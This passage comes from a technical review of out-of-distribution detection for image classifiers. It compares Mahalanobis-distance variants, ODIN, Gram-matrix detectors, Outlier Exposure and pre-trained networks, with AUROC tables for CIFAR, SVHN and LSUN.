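If the Mahalanobis distance mostly uses directions that the logits ignore, combining it with ODIN should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the inputs of the logistic regression that combines the layers. When they tuned and tested on the same OOD set, there was little room for improvement. On DenseNet with CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, for example, the AUROC rose from 98.3% to 99.4%.

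The more informative results come from tuning on SVHN and testing on resized LSUN:

| Network | Training set | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis + ODIN | Class-free | Class-free + ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 98.4% | 99.5% | 93.0% | 99.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 66.3% | 68.8% | 84.6% | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 86.1% | 98.4% | 88.1% | 96.9% |
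| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 43.4% | 51.9% | 76.7% | 56.4% |

In the first three rows, each combination beats both of its parts, by at least eight points in the second and third rows. This is good evidence that the two scores carry different information. The last row shows the risk of learning the weights from one OOD set. In that row, ODIN tuned on SVHN is close to chance on LSUN, and adding it lowers the class-free detector's AUROC by 20 points.

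### Subtracting a class-free Gaussian

A modification of the Mahalanobis distance for near-OOD images removes the very part that Kamoi and Kobayashi found so effective on SVHN. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, define the relative Mahalanobis distance as

$$d_{\text{rel}}^2(x)=\min_c d_c^2(x)-d_0^2(x),$$

where $d_0$ is the distance from the overall mean under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. This is the same quantity as the class-free distance above. Apart from constants, the difference is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between "an image of any kind in the training set" and "an image of this class".

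The two-class example used earlier to introduce the Mahalanobis distance shows the effect. Class A has mean (0, 0) and class B has mean (4, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 4 and the second has variance 0.25. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean is (2, 0). The first feature's overall variance is 8, because the difference between the class means adds 4, and the second feature's is still 0.25.

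| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared class-free distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean of A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−2, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (2, 0), halfway between the classes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 20) | 1,600 | 1,600.5 | −0.5 |

A higher relative distance means a less familiar image. The point halfway between the classes now looks the least familiar, although its ordinary distance is only 1. The point at (0, 20) looks exactly as familiar as the mean of A. The second feature has the same mean and variance in both classes, so its contribution cancels.

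The same cancellation happens in a real network. The overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. Ten class means differ from their average in at most nine directions. Once the features are rescaled so that the within-class covariance is the same in every direction, all the other directions cancel exactly. The relative distance therefore depends on at most nine directions for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100.

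That helps if near-OOD images differ from familiar ones mainly in those directions. Ren and colleagues found roughly this on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. The OOD images were clearly further away than familiar images in the 120 directions of largest variance, but about as far away in the rest. When the distance was summed over the whole feature vector, the remaining directions partly hid the difference.

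On a Wide ResNet-28-10, subtracting the class-free distance raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, and from 88.5% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. The softmax baseline scored 80.1% and 89.3%, so the detector went from trailing it on both pairs to leading by less than one point.

Another experiment replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a neural network that can represent more complicated distributions. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the flow scored 76.1% without the subtraction and 78.3% with it. The flow was slightly better than the plain Gaussian, but adding the subtraction to the Gaussian helped more than switching to the flow.

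This does not conflict with the finding about low-variance directions, because that experiment used SVHN. House numbers are unusual in directions that have little to do with the classes, while a CIFAR-10 image shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier is unusual mainly in directions that separate classes. Subtracting the class-free distance may, however, weaken far-OOD detection, since on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN that distance alone did as well as the full distance. Ren and colleagues' main CIFAR comparisons cover only the near-OOD pairs.

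### Normalising the length of the features

Müller and Hein change the features instead of the distance. Their Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length,

$$\tilde{f}(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2},$$

before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance. Only the direction of the vector then matters.

They made the change because they found that feature lengths in some ImageNet networks vary far more than they would under a Gaussian model. Under that model, the squared length of a feature vector from a class with mean μ and covariance Σ would stay close to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ in a high-dimensional layer.

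On SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis distance tended to increase with the length of an image's feature vector, whether the image was in-distribution or OOD. Müller and Hein found that lengthening the OOD images' feature vectors improved detection and shortening them made it worse. This explains why the detector can fail on synthetic images. A completely black image, for example, produces weak activations and a short feature vector, so the detector can accept it as in-distribution.

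Normalisation also made the variances of the classes more alike, as the tied covariance assumes they are. Müller and Hein measured the average squared relative deviation of each class's variance from the shared estimate. On SwinV2-B, it fell from 0.26 to 0.12, or from a typical deviation of about 51% to 35%. On the ViT that already suited the Mahalanobis distance, it was 0.05 before and after normalisation.

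They report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet networks, and gains on CIFAR. With ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, the normalised detector flagged 81.6% of the NINCO images. Since normalisation leaves the score's formula unchanged, the ordinary detector's poor results on some networks seem to come largely from variation in feature length. Normalisation makes the Gaussian model's errors less harmful without making the model correct.

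### Quantile ranges for the Gram-matrix detector

The Gram-matrix detector's ranges widen as the training set grows, so the test becomes less strict, even though more data should describe each class better. If an entry followed a normal distribution, the largest of 500 values would be on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 5,000 about 3.7.

DEEL's software library, OODEEL, therefore replaces the minimum and maximum with the quantiles $t_q$ and $t_{1-q}$:

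$$\delta(v)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }t_q\le v\le t_{1-q}\\[2pt](t_q-v)/|t_q|&\text{if }v<t_q\\[2pt](v-t_{1-q})/|t_q|&\text{if }v>t_{1-q}.\end{cases}$$

(As printed, the formula divides by the lower quantile in both directions, whereas Sastry and Oore divide by whichever limit the value has crossed.)

With q = 0.01, the upper limit for a bell curve stays near 2.3 standard deviations above the mean however many images are added, and about 2% of familiar values fall outside the range. A small detector might check 2,000 values per image. With the minimum and maximum of 5,000 training images as limits, less than one value per familiar image would be out of range on average, so many images would score zero. With the quantiles, about 40 values would be out of range, giving the detector a graded score.

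DEEL tested the quantile version with six layers of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it reached an AUROC of 99.0% and a TNR95 of 96.0%, close to what Sastry and Oore got with far more layers, so a few layers seem to be enough for this pair of datasets. DEEL says that quantiles worked better than the original minimum and maximum in its experiments, but the notebook has no run with the original version, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

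Quantiles did not solve the problem of unfamiliar content in a familiar style. A toy network trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4 and tested on digits 5 to 9 gave an AUROC of only 63.7%. The notebook scored the same in-distribution images it had used to set the ranges, which should have made the task easier.

### Training the classifier with outliers

Outlier Exposure changes the network instead of the score. During training, it penalises the classifier for giving additional OOD images unequal class probabilities. Sastry and Oore compared two Wide ResNets of the same design, one trained this way and one not. The table gives the TNR95.

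| Pair | Softmax, ordinary training | Softmax, Outlier Exposure | Gram, ordinary training | Gram, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 51.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 37.0% | 73.9% | 25.7% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 14.8% | 56.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 17.4% | 6.0% | 7.4% |

On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure doubles the softmax score's detection rate to 73.9%, while the Gram-matrix detector reaches only 37.8% on the same network. The network must therefore produce information that separates the two datasets, much of which the Gram-matrix score misses. One possible reason is that the training mainly changes the last layers, which have little influence on a score that adds up dozens of normalised layers. Sastry and Oore suspect instead that the ranges are too crude a measure of deviation, and the experiment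 does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The benefit is not general, since neither score improves by more than about a point on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10.

The softmax and Gram-matrix scores make different mistakes, so combining them can help. After Outlier Exposure, with CIFAR-100 vs cropped LSUN, the softmax score flags 69.5% of the OOD images and the Gram-matrix score flags 69.7%. Scaling the Gram-matrix score and subtracting the top probability flags 83.1%. The result also depends on how the scores are combined. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the same subtraction flags 72.9%, almost as many as the softmax score alone, while dividing the Gram-matrix score by the top probability flags 58.5%.

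### Pre-trained networks

The largest improvement on near-OOD pairs comes from starting with a network pre-trained on a much larger image collection. Ren and colleagues compared a Wide ResNet trained from scratch with three pre-trained networks: ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), BiT (a ResNet) and CLIP. They tested ViT and BiT before and after fine-tuning (further training on the CIFAR labels). A network without fine-tuning has no CIFAR classes to predict, so it has no softmax score. The table gives the AUROC.

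| Network | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10: baseline | Mahalanobis | Relative | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100: baseline | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| CLIP, pre-trained only | – | 71.4% | 81.8% | – | 83.6% | 91.2% |
| BiT, pre-trained only | – | 81.4% | 84.6% | – | 86.7% | 89.9% |
| BiT, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 81.4% | 84.6% | 85.7% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
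| ViT, pre-trained only | – | 67.2% | 79.9% | – | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 92.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, switching scores on the Wide ResNet changes the AUROC by at most six points. Replacing that network with the fine-tuned ViT adds 12 points to the softmax baseline and almost 20 to the Mahalanobis distance. With the ViT, the softmax baseline does better than any of the three scores on any other network in the table. Much of the Mahalanobis detector's weakness on near-OOD images therefore comes from the network's features.

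Before fine-tuning, the pre-trained ViT's Mahalanobis AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 is only 67.2%, lower than the Wide ResNet's. A general-purpose network represents many properties unrelated to the CIFAR classes, and the ordinary distance includes them all. The relative distance cancels many of them, which is consistent with its lead of nearly 13 points before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance is slightly better. Ren and colleagues suggest that most features by then help tell classes apart, so there is less to subtract.

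The ViT differs from the Wide ResNet in both architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot show which is responsible for its gain. BiT is also pre-trained but gains much less on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. However, its Mahalanobis results there are identical before and after fine-tuning, which may be a copying error. The pre-training images may also include many of the objects that the test treats as unfamiliar. If so, a detector that does well on CIFAR-10 images could be worse at flagging objects that are absent from the pre-training images too.
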